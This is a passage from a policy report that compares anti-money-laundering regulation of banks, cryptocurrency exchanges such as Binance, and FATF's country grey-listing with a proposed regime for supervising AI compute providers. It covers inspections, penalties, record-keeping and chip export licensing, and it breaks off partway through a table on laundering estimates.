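The Commerce Department can impose strong penalties but does little routine supervision. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can demand exporters' records, investigate violations and, with a foreign government's permission, check where goods ended up. It does not station examiners inside cloud companies or inspect them regularly. In 2024 it had roughly 600 staff for export controls on everything from chips to aircraft parts, while the OCC had more than 3,000 for about 1,000 banks. The OCC's staff also examine loans and capital, so the gap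 in AML supervision is smaller than the gap in total staff. Congress increased the Bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026.

For each export violation, Commerce can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a provider illegally imported 800 chips at $30,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $48 million. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

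Commerce can also cut a company off from American goods, as it did to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, after ZTE falsely claimed to have disciplined employees involved in earlier violations. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The government lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept an outside compliance team. Like the loss of a bank's license, the ban was so severe that the government was unwilling to keep it in place.

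### What a compute supervisor should inspect

The failures at HSBC and TD could have counterparts at a compute provider. An inspector could look for them with a few direct checks:

| What to inspect | How to test it | Similar failure at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Compare purchase records and the power bill with a physical count | No close parallel |
| Share of chip-hours that the provider monitors | Recalculate it from the billing meters | TD left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored |
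| Owners of large customers | Trace a sample again from the original documents | Over half of the Cayman accounts that HSBC Mexico audited in 2006 lacked proper customer information |
| Warnings the provider dismissed | Reread a sample and compare the number of warnings with the number of reviewers | Four people reviewed up to 15,000 alerts a month at HSBC |
| Customers the provider decided to drop | Check that their service actually ended | Over $5 billion moved through TD accounts after the bank had decided to close them |

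Supervising providers would not require a large agency if the threshold were high. If 40 providers had enough chips to serve a customer above the threshold, and two inspectors spent three weeks at each provider every year, the visits would take 240 working weeks, or five to six full-time inspectors. The agency would need more people to follow up on the visits. The largest cloud companies might justify permanent teams of inspectors, as the largest banks do.

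### Penalties that don't encourage needless reports

Regular inspections would also allow smaller fines. A provider has a financial reason to do a required check only if:

fine > profit from skipping it ÷ chance that the government finds out

Suppose a provider would lose a customer with 800 chips if it asked who owned the customer's company. At the prices assumed earlier, skipping the question earns the provider $2.8 million a year. If the government relies on tips and has a 5 percent chance of discovering the failure, the fine must exceed $56 million to deter it. If a yearly inspection has a 70 percent chance of discovering it, the fine only has to exceed $4 million.

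Commerce should fine providers for skipping checks, whether or not the customer turns out to be dangerous. Large fines for each dangerous customer a provider misses would encourage providers to file unnecessary reports to protect themselves. Fines for skipped checks would not have this effect, because a provider that has not traced its customers' owners or counted its chips cannot fix that by sending more reports. Commerce should reserve its heaviest penalties for lying to inspectors or hiding records, which providers can easily avoid without reporting more customers. An executive at each provider should also sign the yearly chip count and staffing figures, and face personal penalties for knowingly signing false ones.

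Supervisors found problems at both banks long before they acted forcefully, so a compute rule should not leave escalation entirely to the agency. A provider that misses a deadline for fixing serious problems should automatically lose the right to add chips until it fixes them, unless the agency publishes a reason to delay the restriction. Existing customers could keep using the provider's services. The Commerce Department could impose such a restriction on foreign data centers through export licenses, but Congress would need to authorize one for American providers that buy their chips in the United States.

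## Extending the duties to cryptocurrency exchanges

Governments have already extended banks' AML duties to a young technology industry, cryptocurrency exchanges. A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send each other without a bank, because many computers keep a shared public ledger of every transfer, called a blockchain. Most people buy and hold tokens through an exchange, a company that swaps them for ordinary money and keeps them in customer accounts, so exchanges were the obvious place to apply the duties. But American authorities took more than ten years to punish the largest exchange for ignoring them.

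### From guidance to regulation

In March 2013, FinCEN published guidance that treated companies exchanging virtual currency for customers as money transmitters, the legal category that covers Western Union. Exchanges therefore had to register, run an AML program, keep records and file suspicious activity reports. People who only bought and spent virtual currency had no such duties. FinCEN had reinterpreted an existing definition instead of writing a new rule, which was quick but led to years of argument about which businesses the definition covered. FinCEN issued its first penalty against a virtual-currency business in May 2015, fining Ripple Labs $700,000.

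FATF extended its standards to the cryptocurrency industry in October 2018 and set out the details in June 2019. Countries had to license or register exchanges, supervise them and make them check customers much as banks do. The European Union brought exchanges under its AML law in January 2020, and since December 30, 2024, it has also required them to send identifying information with every transfer.

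The United States passed its first major crypto statute, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Sidley notes that many issuers already had AML duties under FinCEN's interpretation of money transmission, but the Act makes issuers financial institutions by law. FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed the detailed duties in April 2026. These include an AML program, suspicious activity reports and the technical ability to block or freeze unlawful transactions, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). A separate proposal on identifying customers was open for comment until August 21 (Federal Register, 2026).

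Licensing rules for issuers are arriving before the AML rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's final rule on licensing and supervising issuers takes effect on January 18, 2027, but it leaves AML requirements to a separate rulemaking, according to Money Laundering News, a legal blog. As of early December 2026, FinCEN does not appear to have finished its part, and it proposed to give issuers another 12 months after it does. Until then, issuers have only the older duties of money transmitters.

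### One transfer between two exchanges

The travel rule is the duty to send the payer's and payee's identities along with a transfer. American banks have followed it since the 1990s for transfers of $3,000 or more. Bank payment messages have fields for names, but a blockchain records only an amount and the wallet addresses, which are long strings of characters. Exchanges therefore have to send the names separately.

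Suppose a designer in Paris pays a supplier in Singapore €5,000 in bitcoin, and both use exchanges:

1. The designer enters the supplier's wallet address and name. The address does not show which exchange controls it, so the Paris exchange asks the designer or looks it up through an industry network.
2. The Paris exchange sends the Singapore exchange an encrypted message over that network. It contains the designer's name, account number and home address, an identity number or date and place of birth, and the supplier's name and account number.
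3. The Singapore exchange checks that the supplier's name matches the account. Both exchanges compare the names with sanctions lists.
4. The Paris exchange sends the bitcoin over the blockchain.

The industry agreed on a common data format in 2020, but exchanges have joined several competing networks, and a message sent on one may not reach a firm on another.

If the supplier's exchange is in a country without a travel rule, it may not have joined any network, and the Paris exchange may not trust it with a customer's home address. The industry calls this the sunrise problem because the rule, like sunrise, arrives at different times in different countries. Since September 2023, Britain has required the sending exchange to try to find out whether the other exchange can receive the data. If it can't, the sender must still collect and keep the data before making the transfer. Investigators can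 then find the payer, but nobody has checked who received the money.

The problem is shrinking slowly. FATF's latest survey (2026) found that 83 percent of responding countries had passed a travel rule, up from 73 percent in 2025. Part of that increase arose because fewer countries replied. According to the software firm 21 Analytics, the count rose from 85 of 117 countries to 91 of 109. FATF also reports that almost half of the countries with a travel rule had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. That leaves only about 50 countries that have, seven years after FATF set the standard.

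### Wallets that no company controls

A self-held wallet is software or a small device that stores the secret key to its owner's tokens, which lets the owner send the tokens to anyone without a company's help. AML duties fall on intermediaries, so when two people with such wallets pay each other, nobody has to identify either of them.

An exchange sees self-held wallets only when they send tokens to it or receive tokens from it. When an EU customer moves more than €1,000 to or from their own self-held wallet, the exchange must verify that the customer controls the wallet, for instance by having them send back a tiny sum. This check does not show who gets the tokens next. The proposed American stablecoin rule leaves a similar gap, since issuers would not have to monitor transfers in which they take no direct part. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a payment from a self-held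 wallet to a shop.

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, widens the gap. It consists of blockchain programs that let people trade or lend tokens, sometimes without any company in charge. FATF applies its standards when a person or firm actually controls the program, but countries have trouble identifying who does. Of 142 countries, 44 told FATF that their measures cover DeFi, but only four require a license and only two have ever licensed or registered a DeFi service.

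### The proposals FinCEN dropped in 2026

FinCEN had tried to narrow these gaps. In December 2020 it proposed that banks and money services businesses, which include exchanges, report transfers above $10,000 that involved self-held wallets and keep records of those above $3,000. In 2023 it proposed using its powers under section 311 of the PATRIOT Act against mixers, services that pool users' tokens and pay them out again so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. Banks and exchanges would have had to report transactions linked to foreign mixing, including the wallet and internet addresses involved, according to Daodu (2026), in *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance*.

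On October 5, 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew both the wallet and mixer proposals as part of the administration's "deregulatory agenda". Daodu adds that the mixer notice cites a presidential working group's emphasis on lawful users' right to transact privately. The wallet proposal was already dormant, since the Treasury had listed it as withdrawn in April 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The mixer proposal was the more serious loss to investigators because it was meant to fight ransomware (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*), and ransomware gangs have good reason to hide where their payments go. FinCEN can still act against individual foreign mixers.

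A month later, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a 2020 plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN also withdrew a matching change to the travel rule. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the agencies cited the time that had passed and changes in crypto markets and law. The plan had drawn nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions and push people sending money home toward less supervised channels.

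The agencies' withdrawal of the plan removed no duty that anyone was performing, so the AML blog Anti-money Laundering - WTF? seems too strong in calling it an "abandonment of their statutory and moral responsibilities". But the plan would also have written into the regulation that the travel rule covers cryptocurrency, a point that still rests largely on FinCEN's interpretation. According to Morrison Foerster, the pending stablecoin rule would settle that point for stablecoins.

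### Binance

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017. It soon became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange while moving its staff from China to Japan and elsewhere, and for years it claimed to have no headquarters. Until August 2021, customers could open an account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, which by then were worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Binance had to register with FinCEN because it served many Americans, but it never did. In 2019 it opened a separate American exchange and announced that it would block Americans from the main one. Privately, its staff helped the largest American traders stay by disguising their locations, for instance by re-registering them under foreign companies. Binance also knew that it had customers in Iran and that its system would match them with Americans. The Justice Department counted at least $898 million in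 such trades between 2018 and 2022. One compliance employee joked in a message that the company needed a banner inviting people to launder drug money there. FinCEN found that Binance had never filed a suspicious activity report, although it should have reported more than 100,000 transactions, some of them linked to ransomware, child sexual abuse material and groups such as Hamas.

On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an AML program, running an unlicensed money transmitter and violating sanctions. It agreed to forfeit about $2.5 billion and pay a fine of about $1.8 billion. The $4.3 billion total was roughly three times the $1.35 billion in trading fees that the American derivatives regulator said Binance had earned unlawfully. The settlement was therefore harsher than HSBC's, which cost that bank about five weeks' profit. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned as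 chief executive and paid $50 million. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and the judge gave him four months, which is still more than any senior executive at HSBC or TD Bank served. Zhao probably made the prosecutors' case easier by running the company himself and putting many of his instructions in writing.

Binance had to accept two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and one to FinCEN for five. The government did not choose them until 2024. ICIJ later reported that between July 2024 and July 2025, at least $408 million reached Binance accounts from Huione, a Cambodian group that FinCEN calls a money-laundering concern. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that Binance had dismissed investigators who had found more than $1 billion in transfers linked to Iran. Binance denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. These reports don't prove that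 the monitors failed, because an exchange of that size will always receive some dirty money, but the same thing happened at HSBC.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed out that an Abu Dhabi fund had paid for a $2 billion stake in Binance with a stablecoin from a company linked to Trump's family. The pardon left Binance's own plea in place, but it weakened the personal punishment of its chief executive, which had been the most unusual part of the case.

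On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance within minutes. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026) reports that Binance had enough in reserve to cover 90 percent of the loss and promised to repay customers in full. The theft was a failure of security, not of customer checks, and the dropped mixer rule could not have prevented it. The rule might have helped afterward, when other firms had to spot the stolen tokens. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the FBI asked exchanges and DeFi services to block a list of wallet addresses. An analyst quoted by Condon expects the thieves to split the tokens up and pass them through smaller exchanges for months.

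### Illicit volume before and after regulation

Nobody has shown convincingly whether AML duties reduced crime involving cryptocurrency. The usual source for estimates of this crime is Chainalysis, which sells tracing software and adds up what known criminal addresses receive. In early 2024 it put the illicit total for 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later, after identifying more addresses, it raised the figure to $46.1 billion. For 2025 it counted at least $154 billion, its highest total to date, mainly because countries and companies under sanctions had started to use cryptocurrency on a large scale.

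Independent estimates disagree even more. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin*, estimated that 46 percent of bitcoin transactions up to 2017 were linked to illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, put the share for later years below 3 percent of volume. The two papers used different methods and covered different periods. Speculation also grew enormously between those periods, which lowers the illicit share even if criminals move as much money as before. Chainalysis also cannot detect crimes that took place off the blockchain, such as drug sales for cash that the dealer later pays into an exchange.

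The rise to $154 billion doesn't prove that regulation failed, since total cryptocurrency use also grew and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules. A government that wants to evaluate a compute rule should measure large-scale compute use before the rule takes effect, because it cannot reconstruct those figures afterward.

### Consequences for a compute rule

Binance had operated for six years when it pleaded guilty, ten years after FinCEN issued its guidance. A similar delay would be worse in overseeing computing power, because a developer can train a leading model in a few months. A compute regulator has the advantage of being able to find large providers from chip sales and electricity use before they break any rule. It should require them to register before they serve a customer above the threshold, and inspect them in the first year.

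Exchanges could also move easily, since their business is mostly software. OKX and KuCoin, two large exchanges run through companies in the Seychelles, pleaded guilty in the United States in early 2025 and agreed to pay about $800 million between them. More than a third of the countries that license exchanges now require some offshore firms to get a license too. A data center cannot move like this, but its owner can build the next one in a country with looser rules. The November 2026 remote-access rule addresses this by applying to advanced chips wherever they are, a form of control that FinCEN never had over bitcoin.

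FATF also warns that offshore exchanges open accounts at regulated ones while posing as ordinary customers. Compute resellers could do the same. This could also recreate the sunrise problem, since an operator might have to name its largest users while a reseller in another country has no duty to tell it who they are. Britain's compromise of letting the transfer go ahead without the name would be too weak here, because the operator would not know who was using the chips.

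A developer that owns its chips is like a person who holds cryptocurrency in their own wallet, since in both cases no outside firm has customer records. But anyone can make a wallet for free in a minute, while 800 chips at $30,000 each cost $24 million and need a building with a large power supply. Far fewer people can therefore avoid oversight by owning chips. Developers also have to buy the chips from somebody, so a government could require sellers to record large buyers, much as exchanges identify customers who move tokens into their own wallets.

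The comparison fails in one important respect because a blockchain preserves every transfer, so investigators can start tracing funds years later. In 2022, American agents seized about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, that hackers had taken from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. But tracing does not guarantee recovery. By June 2025, only 3.8 percent of the $1.46 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit that February had been recovered, according to FATF figures reposted by Comsure.

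Computing leaves no public record. Once a training run is over, the only evidence of who rented the chips and for how long may be the provider's logs, which the provider can delete. A compute law should therefore make record-keeping its first duty, starting before the reporting system is ready. It should also require providers to regularly send the regulator a digital fingerprint of their usage logs. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about customers, but an inspector could later use it to tell whether anyone had altered the logs.

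## Getting other countries to comply

A customer who wants to avoid one country's compute rules can rent chips in another, just as a launderer can look for a country whose banks check customers less carefully. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has tried to reduce the number of such countries since 1989. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. FATF and its regional bodies assess each country and publish the ratings, and FATF publicly names the countries with the most serious weaknesses.

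### How FATF grades a country

FATF calls these inspections mutual evaluations because countries' officials carry them out on each other. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describe the main steps:

1. At least six months before the visit, FATF's staff agree on a timetable with the country, which has to show that it meets the standards.
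2. FATF chooses about five experts from governments that have volunteered them, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement.
3. The experts spend about ten working days in the country.
4. They draft a report and discuss it with the country. At least 27 weeks after the visit, FATF's members debate it at a plenary meeting, which has the final say.

The experts give each country two sets of grades. For each of FATF's 40 Recommendations, they judge whether the country has the right laws and institutions, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. For each of 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money, they judge how well the system works, from high to low. A country can score well on the Recommendation about reporting by passing a law that makes banks report suspicious activity. If its banks then report almost nothing, or its police ignore the reports, the country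 will do badly on the outcomes.

A country with poor grades has to report back to FATF more often. It can ask for a better grade on a Recommendation once it has changed its law, but FATF has rarely regraded outcomes between full evaluations, because that would require another visit to the country.

FATF's fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, compared with about a decade for the previous round. Lagarda and Verastegui note that it puts more weight on how well a country's system works in practice. Each report now lists key actions that the country normally has three years to complete. FATF also now assesses financial firms separately from other businesses, such as law firms and estate agents, so good supervision of banks no longer makes up for a failure to supervise lawyers.

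### Onto the grey list and off it

In the previous round, FATF considered a country for listing if, for example, it had one of the two lower grades on at least 20 Recommendations, or poor grades on nine of the 11 outcomes with at least two at the lowest level. The country then had time to improve. According to dates given by FATF (2026), the four countries that joined the grey list in the first half of 2026 did so 17 to 20 months after their evaluations were adopted.

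A country on the grey list commits to an action plan with deadlines. Monaco did this in June 2024. It then gave its financial intelligence unit more resources, asked other countries more often to help seize criminal assets abroad, and punished more breaches of its ownership rules. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to check that the reforms had begun and would last. It removed Monaco from the list on October 30. Haiti, by contrast, has been on the list since June 2021, and Haiti and Cameroon still have work to finish after all their deadlines have passed.

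FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June. FATF then removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It appears to have added none, which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026) adds that FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform.

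FATF's black list is for high-risk countries that have made too little progress or are not cooperating. It contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures, such as restricting financial dealings, to Iran and North Korea, but asks only for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar. It requests neither measure for grey-listed countries.

FATF was slow to adopt public lists. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reports that FATF's members at first could not agree even on a list of countries with good systems. In 2000 and 2001, FATF listed 23 countries and territories outside its membership. After the last of these came off the list in 2006, FATF suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had criticized it. The current listing process dates from 2010.

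### What a listing costs

Governments fear the grey list because they expect foreign banks and investors to withdraw. An IMF working paper gives one of the largest estimates of the damage. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their model was, in simplified form:

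capital inflow = effect of listing + other influences + a fixed amount for each country

They had 2,842 other variables that might affect capital inflows, from American interest rates to credit ratings, which is too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine-learning technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of grey-listing on inflows while holding both sets of variables constant.

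Inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing (95 percent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5 percent). For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less in each quarter of the period studied.

That period ran from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed it to one quarter on either side, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. The wider period may include other troubles that drove investors away, or investors may take time to react. Only about 0.7 percent of the observations came from grey-listings, so a few unusual countries could change the result considerably. A simpler comparison in the paper showed inflows recovering after the initial fall.

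Lagarda and Verastegui used related methods on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and found a much smaller effect. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision, which a country's slower-moving problems would not easily explain. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list.

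Other studies have found smaller effects. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, a 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. The EU Tax Observatory reports that Balakina and colleagues studied 126 countries, 29 of them listed, and found no significant effect on capital flows.

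Case-Ruchala and Nance reexamined a 2019 study by Julia Morse that had found a large drop in bank inflows. Missing data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in Morse's main analysis, and the effect disappeared when they included all 47. Including them all required leaving out the variables that control for other influences, which weakens their result. But leaving out those variables made little difference among the original 10 countries, so the limited set of countries probably explains much of Morse's finding.

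The effect of blacklisting on a country's economy also varies. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries and found that blacklisting had lowered GDP per person in a third of the blacklisted countries.

The grey list probably reduces inflows to developing countries that depend on foreign finance, though by less than the IMF figure. However, governments act on the loss they expect. Banks may pay little attention to FATF's list, since they can buy detailed information about individual clients, but a finance minister who believes they follow it closely will still hurry a law through parliament.

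### Laws for show and other objections

A government that fears being listed by FATF has the most reason to fix what evaluators can check on paper. When FATF reviewed its results in 2022, it found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed received low or moderate grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering. About half had the necessary laws on company ownership, and only about one in ten applied them effectively.

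Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still cost them money. FATF has responded by emphasizing results in its fifth round. Few countries have gone through that round yet, so nobody can say whether it works better.

Poor countries also bear most of the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and of the 18 places now on the grey list, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich. FATF responded to this criticism in October 2024 by changing which countries it considers for listing. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It generally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. FATF expected these changes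 to halve the number of poorer countries under review.

Critics say that powerful members escape penalties. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency of company ownership but did not grey-list it. FATF raised the grade in 2024 because of the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Act's reporting duty no longer covers American companies, so a fair evaluation would now lower the grade again. Still, FATF has sometimes been firm with members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. More recently it grey-listed Turkey and South Africa, both members, for between two and three years each.

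Governments can also use the standards as an excuse to harass their critics. Under FATF's Recommendation 8, countries should protect nonprofits from terrorist financiers. In December 2020 Turkey, citing FATF's requirements, passed a law that let its interior ministry suspend nonprofit officers who faced terrorism charges. Earlier that year, Serbian officials used AML powers to collect bank data on dozens of journalists and civil-society groups.

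In 2023 FATF rewrote Recommendation 8, which covers non-profits, to call for focused and proportionate measures. Its June 2026 statement on the grey list asks countries not to disrupt or discourage humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work or remittances, and says that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. The action plans for Haiti, Kenya and Lebanon repeat the point about charities. This makes it harder for countries to use FATF's standards as an excuse for excessive restrictions, but FATF does not appear to have listed any country for imposing them.

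### Russia's suspension

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier, not because of its AML system, which had received a fairly good evaluation in 2019. Russia can't take part in FATF's meetings, but it must still apply the standards and still belongs to the regional body for Eurasia.

Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, citing its dealings with Iran and North Korea. FATF decides by consensus, and according to press reports China and India were among the members that objected. Russia was on neither the blacklist nor the grey list after the October 2026 meeting. FATF could exclude a large country from its discussions, but it could not use the blacklist, its strongest measure, against one that other members supported. An international body for computing power would probably have the same difficulty with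 China.

### The American method for chips

No international body grades countries on how they oversee computing power. The closest equivalent is probably the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology that each controls under its own law. It does not inspect its members, and because it works by consensus, Russia, which is a member, can block changes to the lists. The United States has therefore mostly acted alone.

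Besides restricting remote access, the November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This differs from a grey-listing in several ways:

| | FATF's grey list | The five-country license requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FATF's members, by consensus | The US Commerce Secretary, who can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser |
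| Basis | A published evaluation | An American judgment that the risk of diversion is "higher-than-normal" |
| Formal effect | FATF monitors the country more closely | Exporters need a license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements |
| Way off the list | An action plan, then a visit | The rule's summary gives none |

None of the five countries is on FATF's grey list, and all except Thailand are FATF members. The US government can evidently have concerns about chips in a country whose bank oversight satisfies FATF.

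The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that if a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the Commerce Department will consider restricting imports from it, requiring more licenses for chips, and downgrading its status under US export controls. The department may also blacklist the people and companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. The five governments had no formal chance to comment before the rule took effect.

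This method is much faster than FATF's. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four of the five countries within weeks, whereas years can pass between a country's bad evaluation and its listing by FATF. But a government that wants the license requirement lifted has no published plan to follow. The exemption for American-owned buyers also makes the rule look like protection for American cloud companies, whatever its purpose. That matters because Commerce needs local police and customs officers to find diverted chips, and some countries, Singapore for example, do not enforce unilateral controls.

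### What an international standard would need

FATF's influence depends partly on the dollar. Banks almost everywhere need access to dollars, so they care what American regulators and large foreign banks think of their country. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. American companies design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them using Dutch machines. But cutting off chips would mainly threaten a country's future data centers, because existing ones can run for years on the chips they have, whereas banks need dollars every day. China also makes its own AI chips, so buyers who are refused could turn to Chinese suppliers.

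FATF also began small, with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, and most of the world joined later through regional bodies. A compute standard could start with even fewer founders, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply most of the essential parts and machines. Some of these countries have already cooperated. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment, in line with American ones. Taiwan's disputed status would make it harder to set up a formal body, but Taiwan already belongs to FATF's Asia-Pacific group under the name Chinese Taipei.

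Peer review requires an agreed standard and countries willing to be graded on it, so control of the chip supply is not enough. Until the United States places a general duty on its cloud companies to identify their customers, it would be asking countries such as Malaysia to accept inspections of a system it doesn't have itself.

FATF's founders started with drug money, which every government was willing to condemn. Few governments in Southeast Asia will treat a Chinese technology company like a drug cartel. Governments there would more readily accept a standard that required providers to identify every customer above a threshold, whatever country the customer came from. The United States could keep its restrictions on Chinese companies as a separate rule.

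Reviews of countries' compute oversight could be cheaper and more concrete than FATF's reviews. If 30 countries had data centers large enough to need review, and five experts spent ten working days in each country every three years, the visits would take 500 expert-days a year. The experts could count chips and trace the owners of a few large customers themselves, so a country could not pass just by adopting a law.

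The founders could also let countries that pass buy chips without individual licenses, a reward that FATF doesn't have. The United States could try this now with the five countries by publishing what each must do to end its license requirement and inviting experts from other chip-supplying countries to check the results.

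## Measuring whether the regime works

FATF's effectiveness grades describe how well a country's institutions do their work, not whether the country has less crime as a result. After more than fifty years of bank reporting, researchers still cannot say how much crime AML rules prevent.

Officials do not agree on what the rules are for. Ferwerda (2018) heard a wide range of answers from policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the European Union, including reducing laundering, fighting drug crime, confiscating assets, stopping tax evasion and complying with FATF's recommendations. A policy could comply with FATF's recommendations without achieving any of the other goals.

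People arguing about AML often confuse three quantities: how much money criminals launder, how much the authorities intercept, and how much crime the rules deter. Governments count what they seize, so the amount intercepted is the only one anybody measures even fairly well.

### How much money criminals launder

The best-known estimate comes from a 2011 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*. It put criminal proceeds in 2009 at 3.6 percent of world output (range 2.3 to 5.5 percent), or $2.1 trillion. It put the amount available for laundering through the financial system at 2.7 percent of output (range 2.1 to 4 percent), or $1.6 trillion.

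UNODC estimated these sums by pooling the results of earlier studies, which covered different countries and crimes and used different methods. The results were fairly close to each other, but that is weak evidence of their accuracy if the studies share assumptions or sources.

UNODC built its own bottom-up estimate for cocaine. It started with retail sales of about $85 billion and subtracted about $1 billion in production costs, mostly payments to farmers. It then estimated that 92 percent of wholesalers' profits and 46 percent of retailers' profits were available for laundering, which came to about $53 billion. Readers can at least dispute each step, but UNODC had to infer the structure of the market from drug seizures, and the estimate covers only one drug.

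The total also depends on what counts as laundering. UNODC's figure falls from 2.7 percent of world output to about 1 percent if it includes only drug trafficking and other transnational organized crime, and it rises if it includes tax evasion. Under English law, laundering covers almost anything people do with property they know or suspect to be criminal. A thief who lives on $30,000 a year in stolen cash may launder all of it by that definition, but none of it by a narrower one that requires an attempt to disguise where the money came from.

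Old estimates of money laundering also stay in use. In 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund cited other people's estimate of 2 to 5 percent of world output, and it became known as the IMF's own figure. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives a UN estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Those sums are 2 and 5 percent of a $40 trillion world economy, and the world economy is now about three times that size.

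### How much the authorities intercept

UNODC estimated that governments seized or froze much less than 1 percent of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent, which would be roughly $3.2 billion in 2009.

Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies the effectiveness of AML policy, made a similar calculation that critics of the system often repeat. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the rounded inputs and argues that governments should scrap the main AML laws. The calculation has two parts:

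share intercepted = $3 billion recovered ÷ $3 trillion in criminal proceeds = 0.1 percent

cost per dollar recovered = $300 billion in compliance costs ÷ $3 billion recovered = $100

The $3 trillion figure is about 3.6 percent, UNODC's share, of the 2018 world economy of roughly $86 trillion. The $3 billion figure looks too low. OCCRP's *Europol*, a news article about an assessment by the EU's police agency, reports that EU countries alone seized about €8.2 billion ($8.8 billion) in 2020 and 2021, or €4.1 billion a year. The Bitfinex seizure by itself exceeded $3 billion.

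The next table repeats Pol's first division with different inputs. The last row uses an estimate that the European Commission often cites, €139 billion a year from the EU's main criminal markets.

| Money recovered or seized in a year | Criminal money it is compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion worldwide (Pol) | $3 trillion, all proceeds | 0.1 percent |
| $3 billion worldwide | $4.7 trillion, UNODC's highest share of output | 0.06 percent |
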